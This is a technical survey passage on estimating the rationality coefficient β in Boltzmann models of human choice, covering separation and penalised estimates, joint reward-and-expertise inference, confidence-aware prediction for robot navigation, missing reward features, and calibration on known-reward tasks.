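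Extra features make this worse because each additional weight lets the regression fit a few of the person's mistakes as if they were real preferences, which makes the remaining answers look more consistent than they were. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) shows that the inflation can be severe even with thousands of observations. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer describe one of its simulations, in which the fitted coefficients were clearly too large with 4,000 observations and 800 features. They also cite a proof that, when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations, the fitted vector tends to the true vector multiplied by a number greater than 1. The estimated direction is therefore about right, but β is too high.

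Reward models for language can easily be in this position. According to Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model represents an answer with 4,096 features. A linear reward fitted to those features with 20,000 comparisons would have about the same ratio of features to data as the simulation. The features of a language model violate the theory's assumption that they are independent draws from a bell curve, so the size of the error could differ considerably.

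Kuchelmeister and van de Geer also worked out how the errors depend on the amount of noise. Their annotator has Gaussian rather than logistic noise, but the comparison roughly carries over. With enough data, quadrupling β doubles their bound on the relative error in β and halves their bound on the error in the direction. A more reliable person's preferences are easier to learn, but their reliability is harder to estimate because β is estimated from their mistakes, which are rare. If the person is very reliable or the data are scarce, the fitted length is no longer a usable estimate of β, though the direction is still estimated about as well as it would be without noise.

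#### When one reward explains every answer

When some weights predict every answer correctly, statisticians call the data *separated*, and the fitted vector has no finite length. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) shows that the risk of separation depends on both the number of features and the strength of the signal. The risk is greatest when the person is consistent and the reward is flexible.

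The problem can also affect just part of the reward. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic curve with a separate strength for each competitor, to 262 basketball games. Because the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, the maximum-likelihood estimate of their strength was minus infinity. The software instead reported −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) explains that the finite numbers in such output only reflect when the optimiser stopped. That paper also found infinite estimates in a related model with 5.5 million observations, so the problem can occur even in large datasets. One can test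 for it in advance by solving a linear program.

The fitted vector can't be usefully split into length and direction if one of its entries is infinite. Suppose the person in the robot example answers ten questions of each type, picking the smoother trajectory ten times and the faster one eight times. The vector's entries are then infinite for smoothness and 1.39 for speed. Dividing by the length gives weights of 1 and 0, which would mean the person does not care about speed, even though they usually picked the faster trajectory.

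#### Remedies

The usual response is to penalise large weights. This keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. If a person picks A in all ten answers and we subtract λu² from the log-likelihood, the fitted u is 1.2 for λ = 1, 2.8 for λ = 0.1 and 4.7 for λ = 0.01. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer prefer to cap the length of the weight vector, because a cap does not pull the estimate down when the data are enough to determine it. But when the data are separated, the estimated β equals the cap.

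Kosmidis and Firth study a penalty that the researcher does not have to tune. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how much the data would reveal about the weights at each candidate value. Because the information shrinks toward zero as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, the penalty rules out infinite estimates. They prove that the estimates are always finite as long as no feature is a combination of the others. For a single repeated question, the method amounts to adding half an answer to each side:

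û = ln((k + ½) / (n − k + ½)),

where k of the n answers were for A. In the robot example this gives ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.04 for smoothness and ln(8.5/2.5) = 1.22 for speed. The split then gives β = 3.3 and weights of 0.93 and 0.37, which is a far more sensible reading of twenty answers than an infinite β and no interest in speed.

The penalty cannot make up for missing information in the answers. With ten answers to one question, the estimate can never exceed 3.04, even if the person's true value is 10. Kosmidis and Firth warn that, at any confidence level, the usual intervals will miss the true value if it is large enough.

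A third option is the one that Ghosal and colleagues mentioned, averaging over the possible rewards instead of picking the best one for each β. The integrated likelihood is

L(β) = ∫ P(choices | β, w) p(w) dw,

where p(w) is a prior over the weights that respects the anchor. The difference from joint maximisation can be dramatic. Imagine ten unrelated pairs of options. In each, one option is better by 1, either could be the better one with equal probability, and the person answers each question once. Joint maximisation assumes that every answer was right and concludes that β is infinite. Averaging gives each answer a probability of ½ whatever β is, so L(β) is flat. That is the correct conclusion, since a perfectly reliable person and one who tosses a coin would produce the same kind of data. Joint estimation learns about β only when the reward model ties different answers together, as shared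 weights do, so that some of them can count as mistakes.

### Estimating both from demonstrations

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, applied joint estimation to people steering a robot. They wanted the robot to recognise novices so that it could offer them more help and avoid mistaking clumsy steering for a preference. Their β is a temperature, the inverse of the rationality coefficient, so a low value means an expert. This report calls their temperature α and, as before, uses β = 1/α for the rationality coefficient.

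Their method first works out how a person with given weights θ and temperature α would steer. For every state, it computes Q(s, a) for each action from the values of the states that action can lead to, then computes V(s) from these Q-values using the entropy-bonus formula from the discussion of tasks with many steps. It repeats both updates until the values settle. The settled values give the probability of each action, and multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory gives the likelihood of the demonstration.

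The simpler of the two methods takes a list of weight vectors and a list of temperatures, and assigns equal probability to every pair. It multiplies each pair's probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that pair, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Summing over the weight vectors gives the probability of each temperature, and vice versa.

A small case shows what this achieves. A short route crosses a restricted zone, and a detour takes one step more. A careful person puts 0.7 of the weight on avoiding the zone and 0.3 on path length, and a hasty person does the reverse, so the detour is better by 0.4 for one and worse by 0.4 for the other. The person steering takes the detour three times out of four. Starting from equal belief in four combinations, the robot arrives at these probabilities:

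| | β = 5 (α = 0.2) | β = 0.5 (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 39% | 36% |
| Hasty | 1% | 24% |

The robot gives a 75% probability that the person is careful. That probability would have been 98% if the robot had assumed β = 5, and 60% if it had assumed β = 0.5. The robot has learned almost nothing about β, and gives a 40% probability that it is 5.

#### The simulations

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested the list method in five grid environments with roads, restricted areas, slow zones and busy zones. Each run used 5 to 20 weight vectors and six temperatures from 0.01 to 10 (β from 100 to 0.1). In each of 300 runs, a simulated person gave 20 demonstrations. About five demonstrations were enough to distinguish low, medium and high expertise in most runs, while estimating the weights took about 15. Temperatures of 5 and 10 were hard to tell apart because behaviour is nearly random at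 both, though results improved with 40 demonstrations.

When the robot assumed a wrong temperature instead of estimating it, the error in state values was about 100 times larger. This figure overstates the benefit over a sensible default, because the researchers deliberately took the wrong temperature from a different expertise group and the joint method always had the true temperature and weights on its list. When they removed the true combination from the list, the average error in the temperature tripled and the error in state values became about six times larger.

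The second method replaces the list with a random search over a fine grid of weights and temperatures. It recomputes the values as it goes and is more likely to accept a step that makes the demonstrations more probable. In another 100 simulated cases, all with true weights missing from the list, the two methods recovered the relative weights about equally well. The cosine similarity between true and estimated weights, which is 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.90 for the search and 0.88 for the list. The list method's temperature errors were about 1.5 times as large as the search's, but it ran four times as fast.

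#### Which anchor the bounded weights supply

In the list method, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. The search method only requires the sum to stay below a chosen limit, and in the simulations each weight lies between 0 and 1. As with comparisons, such limits don't fix the scale on their own. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.3 with α = 1 fit exactly as well as weights of 1 and 0.6 with α = 2.

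Carreno-Medrano and colleagues gave the weights a flat prior and the temperature a normal prior with a mean of 5.005 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Among combinations that fit equally well, the temperature prior favours those with a temperature closer to 5, but the weights must grow with the temperature and can only do so until they hit a limit. In the example, the most probable combination has α = 2, where the larger weight equals 1. In practice, the first limit the weights reach fixes the scale, unless the temperature reaches 5 before that. Their reported estimates are averages over the search, so they fall somewhat short of the limit.

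The true weights in the simulations summed to 1. If the search allowed larger sums, it would overestimate the temperature even with unlimited demonstrations, and part of the reported temperature error would come from mismatched anchors. The paper also mentions a reward for reaching the goal. If that reward were a fixed amount, it would be another anchor, but the published formula contains only terms multiplied by the unknown weights.

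A separate search over the temperature is also unnecessary in this model. The probabilities depend only on θ/α, so one could set α to 1, fit the weights without constraints, and then split the result into θ and α, as with comparisons.

#### Six real users

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues then applied the list method to recordings of users steering a simulated robot through a warehouse. The users had first marked preferred roads and restricted areas. Six users had usable recordings, with one trajectory each. The list contained five temperatures and 19 weight vectors over three features.

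Three users had estimated temperatures of about 0.3 (β of about 3.4), and three had estimates of 0.87 to 1.0 (β of about 1). The two with the highest temperatures took the longest paths and drove the wrong way along roads most often, so their estimates are plausible. User 07's estimate of 0.87 is harder to explain, because this user took 132 steps, fewer than two of the supposed experts, and also turned less often than two of them. The robot's belief had two peaks: either user 07 was skilled and did not care about using the roads, or was unskilled and did not care about avoiding restricted areas. One trajectory was not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the average that the paper reports does not match either of them.

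The users' real weights were unknown, so the estimates could not be checked directly. Trajectories planned from the inferred weights were shorter than the users' own and broke fewer rules in most cases. This is encouraging, but many other reasonable weights would give the same result.

The researchers say that only the relative size and order of the temperatures matter here, but even these depend on the anchor when users have different weights. Users 02 and 06 both have a temperature of 0.30 when the weights sum to 1. User 02's weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and user 06's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Rescaling both weight vectors to length 1 gives a β of about 2.0 for user 02 and 2.4 for user 06. The gap between the two groups remains when the anchor changes, but the ranking within a group might change.

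### Work since 2025

Inverse reinforcement learning has advanced considerably since then, but the designer usually still sets β, as in the baseline that Kim and colleagues studied. Bajgar and colleagues developed a method that can learn a distribution over rewards from the raw pixels of Atari games. They note that most current Bayesian methods need β as an input, and in their main experiments they gave the learner the value used to generate the demonstrations. They call estimating β along with the reward an exciting direction for future work.

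Bajgar and colleagues measured how assuming the wrong β affects learning. They generated grid-world demonstrations with four values of β, from near-random to optimal, and trained a learner assuming each value on each set of demonstrations, over 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true one, and overall a slight underestimate was safer than an overestimate. They scored the learner on how closely its probability for the best action matched the demonstrator's. This score does not directly show whether the learner had the right reward.

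In two of their environments, they may have largely estimated β already. They held β fixed but let training adjust the standard deviation of the reward prior. If the prior had a mean of zero, doubling that standard deviation would change the predicted choices exactly as doubling β would. Their prior has a mean of −1, so the equivalence is only approximate.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own coefficient, so that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ). A person carrying a cup past a laptop may keep the cup upright with great care and pay little attention to the laptop. Their demonstrations cannot show whether the laptop feature has zero weight or a zero coefficient. Values above zero are also ambiguous, because the choices reveal only each product βᵢθᵢ. Requiring the weight vector to have length 1 adds one constraint,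 but separating the weights from the coefficients for k features takes k constraints.

Merker and colleagues resolve this by having the robot look for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot names such a feature and asks for new demonstrations with it in mind. The learner then gives the feature a low coefficient in the old demonstrations and a high one in the new. Both values come from tuning on simulated people, not from the joint fit.

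In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations given without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's own attempt made it worse by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant but small. The explanation in the study always named the right feature, whereas a deployed robot would sometimes name the wrong one.

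### When the reward leaves something out

Another weakness of joint estimation is that it treats choices as mistakes when they depend on a feature that the reward model lacks. The model cannot represent the person's reasons for those choices, and more data does not fix this. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) illustrates the problem with a causal diagram in which both random noise and unobserved features influence the person's answers. A learner that has only the answers and the observed features can easily confuse the effects of noise with those of unobserved features.

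Suppose a person wants a robot arm to keep away from their laptop, with a weight of 0.6, and from their body, with a weight of 0.8. Their β is 5. The robot's reward model has a feature for distance from the laptop but none for distance from the body. In each comparison, one path is a unit farther from the laptop and equally likely to be a unit farther from or closer to the body. When it is farther from both, β times the reward difference is 5 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 7, and the person picks it 99.9% of the time. When it is closer to the body, the product is 5 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −1, and they pick it 27% of the time. On average they pick it 63.4% of the time, so with the laptop feature's weight fixed at 1, the robot estimates β as ln(0.634/0.366), or 0.55, instead of 5.

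A more reliable person can get an even lower estimate of β. When the true β is 2, the estimate is 0.72, and when the true β is 20, it is 0.04. The more reliable person follows the more important feature in nearly every conflict, so their answers look random with respect to the laptop.

If the missing feature always agrees with the known one, the robot overestimates β instead. The person then picks the path farther from the laptop 99.9% of the time, so the robot estimates β as 7 and becomes confident in a reward that ignores the person's body. Both outcomes appeared with real people in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). People demonstrated keeping a robot away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature. When none of the robot's features explained the demonstrations, it had low confidence in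 every candidate reward, so a low β is a useful warning that the reward model is incomplete. But staying away from the person often also meant staying away from the laptop. The robot then took the demonstrations as evidence about the laptop, and became more certain of this as it saw more of them.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies strongly on having the right features and could misjudge a person's expertise without them. One can partly check for this by testing whether the fitted β predicts answers to easier questions. In the first version of the laptop example, a β of 0.55 predicts that the person will pick a path three units farther from the laptop 84% of the time. They would actually pick it 99.7% of the time, because a gap that large outweighs any conflict over the body. The check would miss the problem in the second version, where the two features always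 change together, until someone designs a comparison in which they don't.

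## Updating the coefficient during interaction

The methods described so far hold β constant across the data. A robot working near people can instead re-estimate β after every action, and lower it when a person's behaviour fits none of the robot's hypotheses about what they want. β then measures how well the robot's model fits the person at that moment. A feature missing from the model can make sensible behaviour look random, as in the laptop example, and the robot should then rely less on its predictions.

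### Predicting where a person will walk

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea for a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. The paper calls β "model confidence". The drone's model assumes the person is taking the shortest route to a known spot. The value of a step is minus the sum of its length and the distance left afterwards, and the Boltzmann model turns these values into probabilities. Measuring the reward in metres fixes its scale, so the person's steps can identify β.

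If the goal is 5 metres away, a one-metre step straight towards it has a value of −5, and a one-metre step sideways has a value of −6.1. The straight step is about 60,000 times as likely as the sideways one when β = 10, but only 6% more likely when β = 0.05.

The drone stores a belief, meaning a probability for each of about ten values of β. After each step the person takes, Bayes' rule updates it:

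new belief in β ∝ P(step | β) × old belief in β.

The drone predicts the next step under each β and averages the predictions, weighting each by its belief in that β. Repeating this several steps ahead gives a distribution over possible positions that spreads out with each step. The planner rejects any point on a path where the estimated chance of a collision is above 1%.

Here is one update with two values of β and invented probabilities. The remaining probability in each column belongs to other steps.

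| | High β | Low β |
|---|---|---|
| Step towards the goal | 80% | 15% |
| Step to the left | 2% | 12% |

The drone starts with a probability of 50% on each value of β. When the person steps left, the probability of the high β falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.12), or 14%. The predicted probability that the next step is towards the goal drops from 47.5% to 24%, and the probability of another step to the left rises from 7% to 11%. The drone leaves more room on every side because its prediction is now spread over more directions, but it has not inferred that the person is avoiding something.

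When the person might be heading for one of several places, the drone keeps a joint belief over destinations and values of β. Its estimate of β then stays high if the person walks towards any known destination, and falls only if the path fits none of them.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. The drone either updated β or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the updating drone stayed farther from them than either fixed version and reached its goal sooner. When people visited two known goals and then headed for an unknown one, all three versions kept similar distances from them, but the updating drone reached its goal several seconds sooner.

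The drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people at the spill than the one that updated β. This is surprising because 0.05 was the setting that placed the least confidence in the model. It happened possibly because a very diffuse prediction puts too little probability on the places where the person is most likely to be. The results also do not show that updating beats a well-chosen intermediate value, since Fisac and colleagues chose the two fixed values as opposite extremes, differing by a factor of 200.

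### Letting the belief recover

With Bayes' rule alone, the belief changes too slowly. With the probabilities in the table, ten steps towards the goal put the odds on the high β at about 19 million to 1. If the person then turned left, it would take ten steps in that direction before the low β became more probable, and by then the drone might have hit them.

Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift back towards equal probabilities between observations. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, write a drift of this kind as

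belief before the next observation = (1 − ε) × current belief + ε × starting belief.

With ε = 0.1 and a starting belief of 50%, two steps to the left are enough in the example to make the robot favour the low β. The first lowers its belief in the high β to 72% and the second to 28%. The robot also recovers faster, since after ten steps to the left it needs to see only two steps towards the goal, instead of eleven, to favour the high β again. The drawback is that its belief in the high β can never be above 95% at the start of a step, so it remains slightly cautious even around someone who has been predictable for an hour.

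Nakamura and Bansal applied this to a self-driving car that uses a neural network to predict how other drivers will steer and accelerate. The network outputs a most likely action and a covariance, which describes how far the actual action might be from it. Their method divides the covariance by β. This is still a Boltzmann model, in which the reward falls with the squared distance from the predicted action. At β = 1, the network's covariance is unchanged. Their lower value of β was 0.03, which makes the standard deviation 5.8 times as large.

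Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two scenes from a driving dataset. In one, another car made a U-turn from the far lane. With the updated β, the self-driving car detected the possible collision 52 metres before the stop line and stopped safely. With the raw predictions, it detected the possible collision only 10 metres before the line, braked as hard as it could and crashed. The outcomes were the same in the second scene, where a driver ran a stop sign. They had looked for scenes where the network was likely to do badly, and they tuned the lower β by hand on these two. The results therefore illustrate the method but cannot show how often it would help or cause needless braking.

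They also found that raising the lower β delayed the return of confidence. This is because, under the Gaussian formula, the odds on β = 1 rise by a factor of 1/β_low when the other driver does exactly what the network predicted. That factor is 33 for a lower value of 0.03 but only 10 for 0.1. The choice of candidate values therefore affects how fast the belief changes as well as how wide the predictions can get.

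### Navigation studies since 2025

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with a wheeled robot among up to five people. Earlier demonstrations had used slow robots and at most two people because the predictions took so long to compute. Running 8,192 simulated walks in parallel on a graphics processor made it possible to update the prediction for one person about 125 times a second. In the experiment with five people and 21 possible destinations, the rate was 11 times a second.

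At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people filled most of the free space in the room. Lu and colleagues then ruled out fast movement for anyone who appeared on camera to be standing still. They also reset the belief to uniform whenever a person left a goal, a more abrupt version of what the drift term does. The robot still had some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. People also adjusted their paths to the robot, although Fisac and colleagues assume in their model that people do not. Lu and colleagues did not test a fixed β, so their experiments show that the update is fast enough for a crowded room, but not how much it contributes to safety.

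Other recent work keeps the updating but changes what the robot estimates. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to estimate a coefficient that is either 1, for a person concerned about danger from the robot, or 0, for one who isn't. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) replaces β with a set of "level-k" strategies, in which a person at each level responds to a partner who reasons one level below. The robot compares the observed motion with what each strategy predicts and uses a forgetting factor to discount old evidence.

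Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, measure a predictor's errors when simulated people respond to the robot's plan, and set the safety margins from those errors. This method doesn't require interpreting a coefficient, and in their simulations it struck a good balance between efficiency and consideration for people. But the margins depend on how realistically the simulated people behave.

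### Learning less from corrections the robot cannot explain

In the navigation studies, β affects only the robot's predictions. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues) uses β to decide how much a robot arm should learn from a person. When learning from demonstrations, the robot keeps a joint belief over 19 unit-length weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When β is near zero, every weight vector predicts almost the same behaviour, so a demonstration that only a low β can explain hardly changes the robot's belief about the weights.

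In one test, 12 people demonstrated keeping a cup away from a laptop, a behavior the robot had a feature for. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β. The estimate peaked at 100 for the highlighted example but at about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had brought the cup too close. A few poor demonstrations can therefore greatly lower the estimate even when the robot has the right feature.

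Corrections need a faster method, since the person pushes the arm while it is moving. The researchers first work out how the push changes the features of the trajectory, such as its height above the table. They then find the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions of the push (7 for an arm with 7 joints), and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Take λ = 1 and an actual push with a squared size of 12. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 11, β̂ is 3.5. If it is 5, β̂ is 0.5. Much of that second push did nothing for any feature the robot knows, which suggests that the person was trying to change something else.

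To interpret these numbers, the researchers collected corrections from 12 more people, telling each of them what to correct. They computed β̂ with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model. The estimates were significantly higher when the model included the feature, and the robot uses the two distributions to convert a new β̂ into a probability that it can explain the correction. The scale of β̂ doesn't affect this probability if the same λ is used throughout, because halving λ doubles both the new estimate and those used for the conversion.

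The usual learning rule shifts the weights in proportion to the change in the features. The new rule multiplies that shift by a fraction between 0 and 1, which depends on the probability that the correction is explainable. If the usual rule would raise a weight by 0.5 and the fraction is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.05.

#### The user study

Another 12 people then corrected the arm as it carried a cup. In two tasks it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in only one of the two tasks. Every participant used both the usual rule, with a fixed β, and the new one, without knowing how either worked. Before each task, they watched the faulty movement and the one they should teach.

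When the robot lacked the feature, the new rule brought its movement significantly closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001). The weights also fluctuated less during learning, and participants reported less unintended learning in the survey. When the robot had the feature, the rules did not differ significantly on either measure of learning. This is reassuring, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small loss in learning. Participants rated the two rules about the same on whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted. This makes sense because ignoring a correction about the cup's angle keeps the robot from learning something false about the table but does not straighten the cup.

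### What a low estimate can mean

A low β̂ can have at least three causes. The person may have been careless, the robot may lack a feature the person cares about, or the Boltzmann model may not fit how people choose. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the last two. They also warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when its reward model is flexible enough to explain almost any single demonstration.

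One of their own tests shows how hard the distinction is. They asked people to keep the cup close to the table while moving it down from a shelf. The robot's feature summed the cup's distance from the table over the whole trajectory, so the best demonstration would lower the cup immediately and then slide it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, and the robot could not infer with confidence what they wanted from a single demonstration. The robot may have lacked a feature for smooth movement, or it may have had the right reward but the wrong model of how people carry it out, and the demonstrations fit both explanations. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot did identify the right feature, with a reasonably high β.

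Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) add another cause in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The robot may have learned the feature, but in a form that fails in new surroundings. For example, if a vase stood on the laptop during training, the robot may have learned to avoid the vase's position. They point out that earlier methods each assumed a single cause, either a noisy person or a missing feature.

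#### Data that could separate the causes

Repeating the task helps identify carelessness, because a careless person's errors should vary between attempts, whereas a feature the robot is missing should push the person in the same direction each time. Changing the surroundings can then help tell the other causes apart. If people stop making a detour once someone mops up the coffee, the robot was probably missing a feature for the spill. If they lower the cup gradually over every table, the cause is more likely a general habit.

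Lourenço and colleagues use corrections made near an object to check whether one of the robot's existing features relates to that object. If one does, the robot retrains it on artificially varied examples. Otherwise, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. They tested this with a simulated arm.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), if β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot stops updating its reward and asks the person to teach it a new feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes the teaching method. The person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. Each position on the path should score at least as high on the feature as every later one, so a single movement supplies many comparisons. Non-experts taught useful features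 in an online study with a simulated arm, though the benefit for the final reward was less clear when they did the teaching.

Teaching a feature also tests the diagnosis that it was missing. If it was, β̂ should rise on later corrections. The test must use later corrections because adding a feature with an adjustable weight can hardly worsen the fit to the old ones.

A user study by Merker and colleagues gives some evidence of how much the coefficients matter. Their robot explains which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. The gain depended on using unequal coefficients for that feature in the old and new demonstrations. When the learner weighted everything equally, the new demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. Applying the unequal coefficients to demonstrations given without an explanation also removed most of the explanation's advantage, and the remaining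 difference was not significant. Much of the gain therefore came from knowing which features to trust in which demonstrations. However, the robot needs the explanation to justify those coefficients, since people who only watched its attempt often misidentified the problem. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) extends this approach to comparisons, using the neglected features to correct the robot's initial belief and to direct the person's attention when it asks a question.

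Researchers can test the choice model itself by telling the person exactly which reward to pursue and making sure the robot has every feature in that reward. If β̂ is still low and the person is following the instructions, a missing feature cannot be the reason.

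## Calibrating on tasks whose reward is known

In a calibration task, an experimenter tells the person which reward to pursue, for instance that each step on a red tile loses 1 point and each step on a blue tile gains 2. The reward gaps are then known, so β is the only unknown in the Boltzmann model. The experimenter records the person's feedback and finds the β that makes that feedback most likely. The robot uses this value later, when the person pursues a reward of their own.

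### The estimate and its precision

Let r be the assigned reward and cᵢ the person's choice on question i. The log-likelihood of all the choices is

ln L(β) = Σᵢ [β · r(cᵢ) − ln Σ exp(β · r(b))],

where the inner sum runs over every option b in question i. Its slope with respect to β is

Σᵢ [r(cᵢ) − Eᵢ(β)],

where Eᵢ(β) is the average reward that someone with coefficient β would earn on question i. The log-likelihood peaks where the slope is zero, so the best estimate is the β at which the model's predicted average reward equals the average the person actually earned. The predicted average rises steadily with β, so at most one value fits.

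Suppose the better option in each comparison is worth 1 and the worse one 0. A person who chooses correctly in 18 of 20 comparisons earns an average of 0.9. The model predicts an average of 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), which equals 0.9 when β = ln 9, or about 2.2.

The standard error of β is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total variance of the rewards under the model. A comparison with gap Δ and probability p of a correct answer has variance Δ²p(1 − p). For 20 comparisons with a gap of 1 and 90% accuracy, the total is 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8, which gives a standard error of about 0.75. An exact 95% interval for the person's accuracy runs from 68% to 99%, which corresponds to a β between 0.8 and 4.4. Twenty questions are therefore enough to rule out random choice, but not to distinguish a fairly careless person from a very reliable one.

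A perfect score has no finite best-fitting β. If the person gets all 20 right, though, the result still gives a lower bound, because someone with a β below 1.8 would do so less than 5% of the time. Reliable people often get perfect scores; someone with β = 3 gets one 38% of the time.

The slope depends on the person's choices only through the total reward they earned, so the estimate is easy to compute but doesn't reflect the pattern of errors. Suppose there are ten questions with a gap of 1 and ten with a gap of 3. One person misses three questions with a gap of 1, and another misses one question with a gap of 3. Both lose 3 points, so both get a β of about 1.2, although the second person may judge very well and have pressed the wrong key once.

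#### Which gaps to use

Questions with tiny or huge reward gaps reveal little about β, because everyone answers the tiny-gap questions almost at random and almost everyone gets the huge-gap questions right. The table shows what 20 comparisons would reveal about a person whose β is 2.

| Reward gap | Correct answers | Chance that all 20 are correct | Standard error of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | under 0.1% | 4.5 |
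| 0.5 | 73% | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 18% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 6.6 |

The standard error formula is of little use in the last two rows, because the person usually answers every question correctly there, which leaves no finite estimate of β. In theory, the standard error is smallest when the gap is about 2.4/β, where the person is right 92% of the time. Even then, it is about 1.5β/√n for n questions, or 34% of β with 20 questions. Reducing it to 10% of β takes about 230 questions.

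The experimenter does not know β in advance, so it makes sense to start with a range of reward gaps and then concentrate on the informative ones. A range also helps distinguish a low β from occasional random answers.

The same condition holds for demonstrations if the result of every action is certain and the entropy bonus has weight 1/β. It does not hold exactly in the version Ghosal and colleagues use, which fixes the weight at 1, but a numerical search can still find the most likely β.

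### Calibration with simulated people

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration in 10-by-10 grid worlds with tiles in four colours and a goal in one corner. A reward function gave each colour a value, and the four values formed a unit vector. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons and stops. For a stop, the person sees the robot's planned path and chooses where it should halt.

For each type of feedback, the learner chose four calibration rewards at random and collected five pieces of feedback under each. It fitted β to these 20 pieces, then received five more under a new reward that it had to infer. The researchers compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with an "oracle" that used the true value. They scored each method by its normalised regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 if the behaviour is no better than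 random.

When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted β beat the default for very noisy people and did about as well as the oracle for all three types of feedback. The mean error in β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. The paper does not define this error. For comparisons, it can hardly be a relative error of 6%, because 20 ideal questions leave a standard error of 34%. It could be an absolute error among people with low coefficients.

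#### People with systematic biases

Real people also make errors that are not random, so the researchers simulated three biases:

- **Myopia:** the person discounts later rewards too heavily.
- **Extremal bias:** the person focuses on the most intense moment of a path and neglects the rest.
- **Optimism or pessimism:** the person overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes.

Each simulated person had a β of 1 relative to their own biased view of the task. The oracle's model now included the exact bias, while the other two methods still assumed the Boltzmann model.

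With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. In one test that combined myopia and extremal bias, regret was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) with the default, 0.11 (0.08) with the fitted β and 0.05 (0.10) with the oracle. Fitting also helped substantially with myopic comparisons at the bias levels where the reward could be recovered at all, but the improvement with myopic stops was slight and not significant. In a simulated car on a three-lane road, fitting again helped with myopia and extremal bias.

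Fitting β to a biased person's choices helps because a low β weakens the learner's inferences, but it cannot correct for the bias. For example, if a person always takes the nearer of two coins, and that coin is worth 1 more in 15 of 20 calibration tasks and 1 less in the other five, the fitted β is ln 3, or about 1.1. The learner will then treat every later choice as moderate evidence that the nearer coin is worth more. A learner that modeled the habit would infer nothing about the coins' values, because the person would have taken the nearer coin whatever it was worth.

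A similar failure occurred in the simulations. When the simulated people were extremely myopic, Boltzmann models with many different rewards fitted their behaviour closely and about equally well. When they were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, every candidate reward fitted about equally badly. Adjusting β could not identify the true reward in either case.

#### Choosing what to ask for

Calibrating each type of feedback separately also helps the robot decide what to ask for. The robot asks the question that is expected to most reduce the entropy of its belief about the reward.

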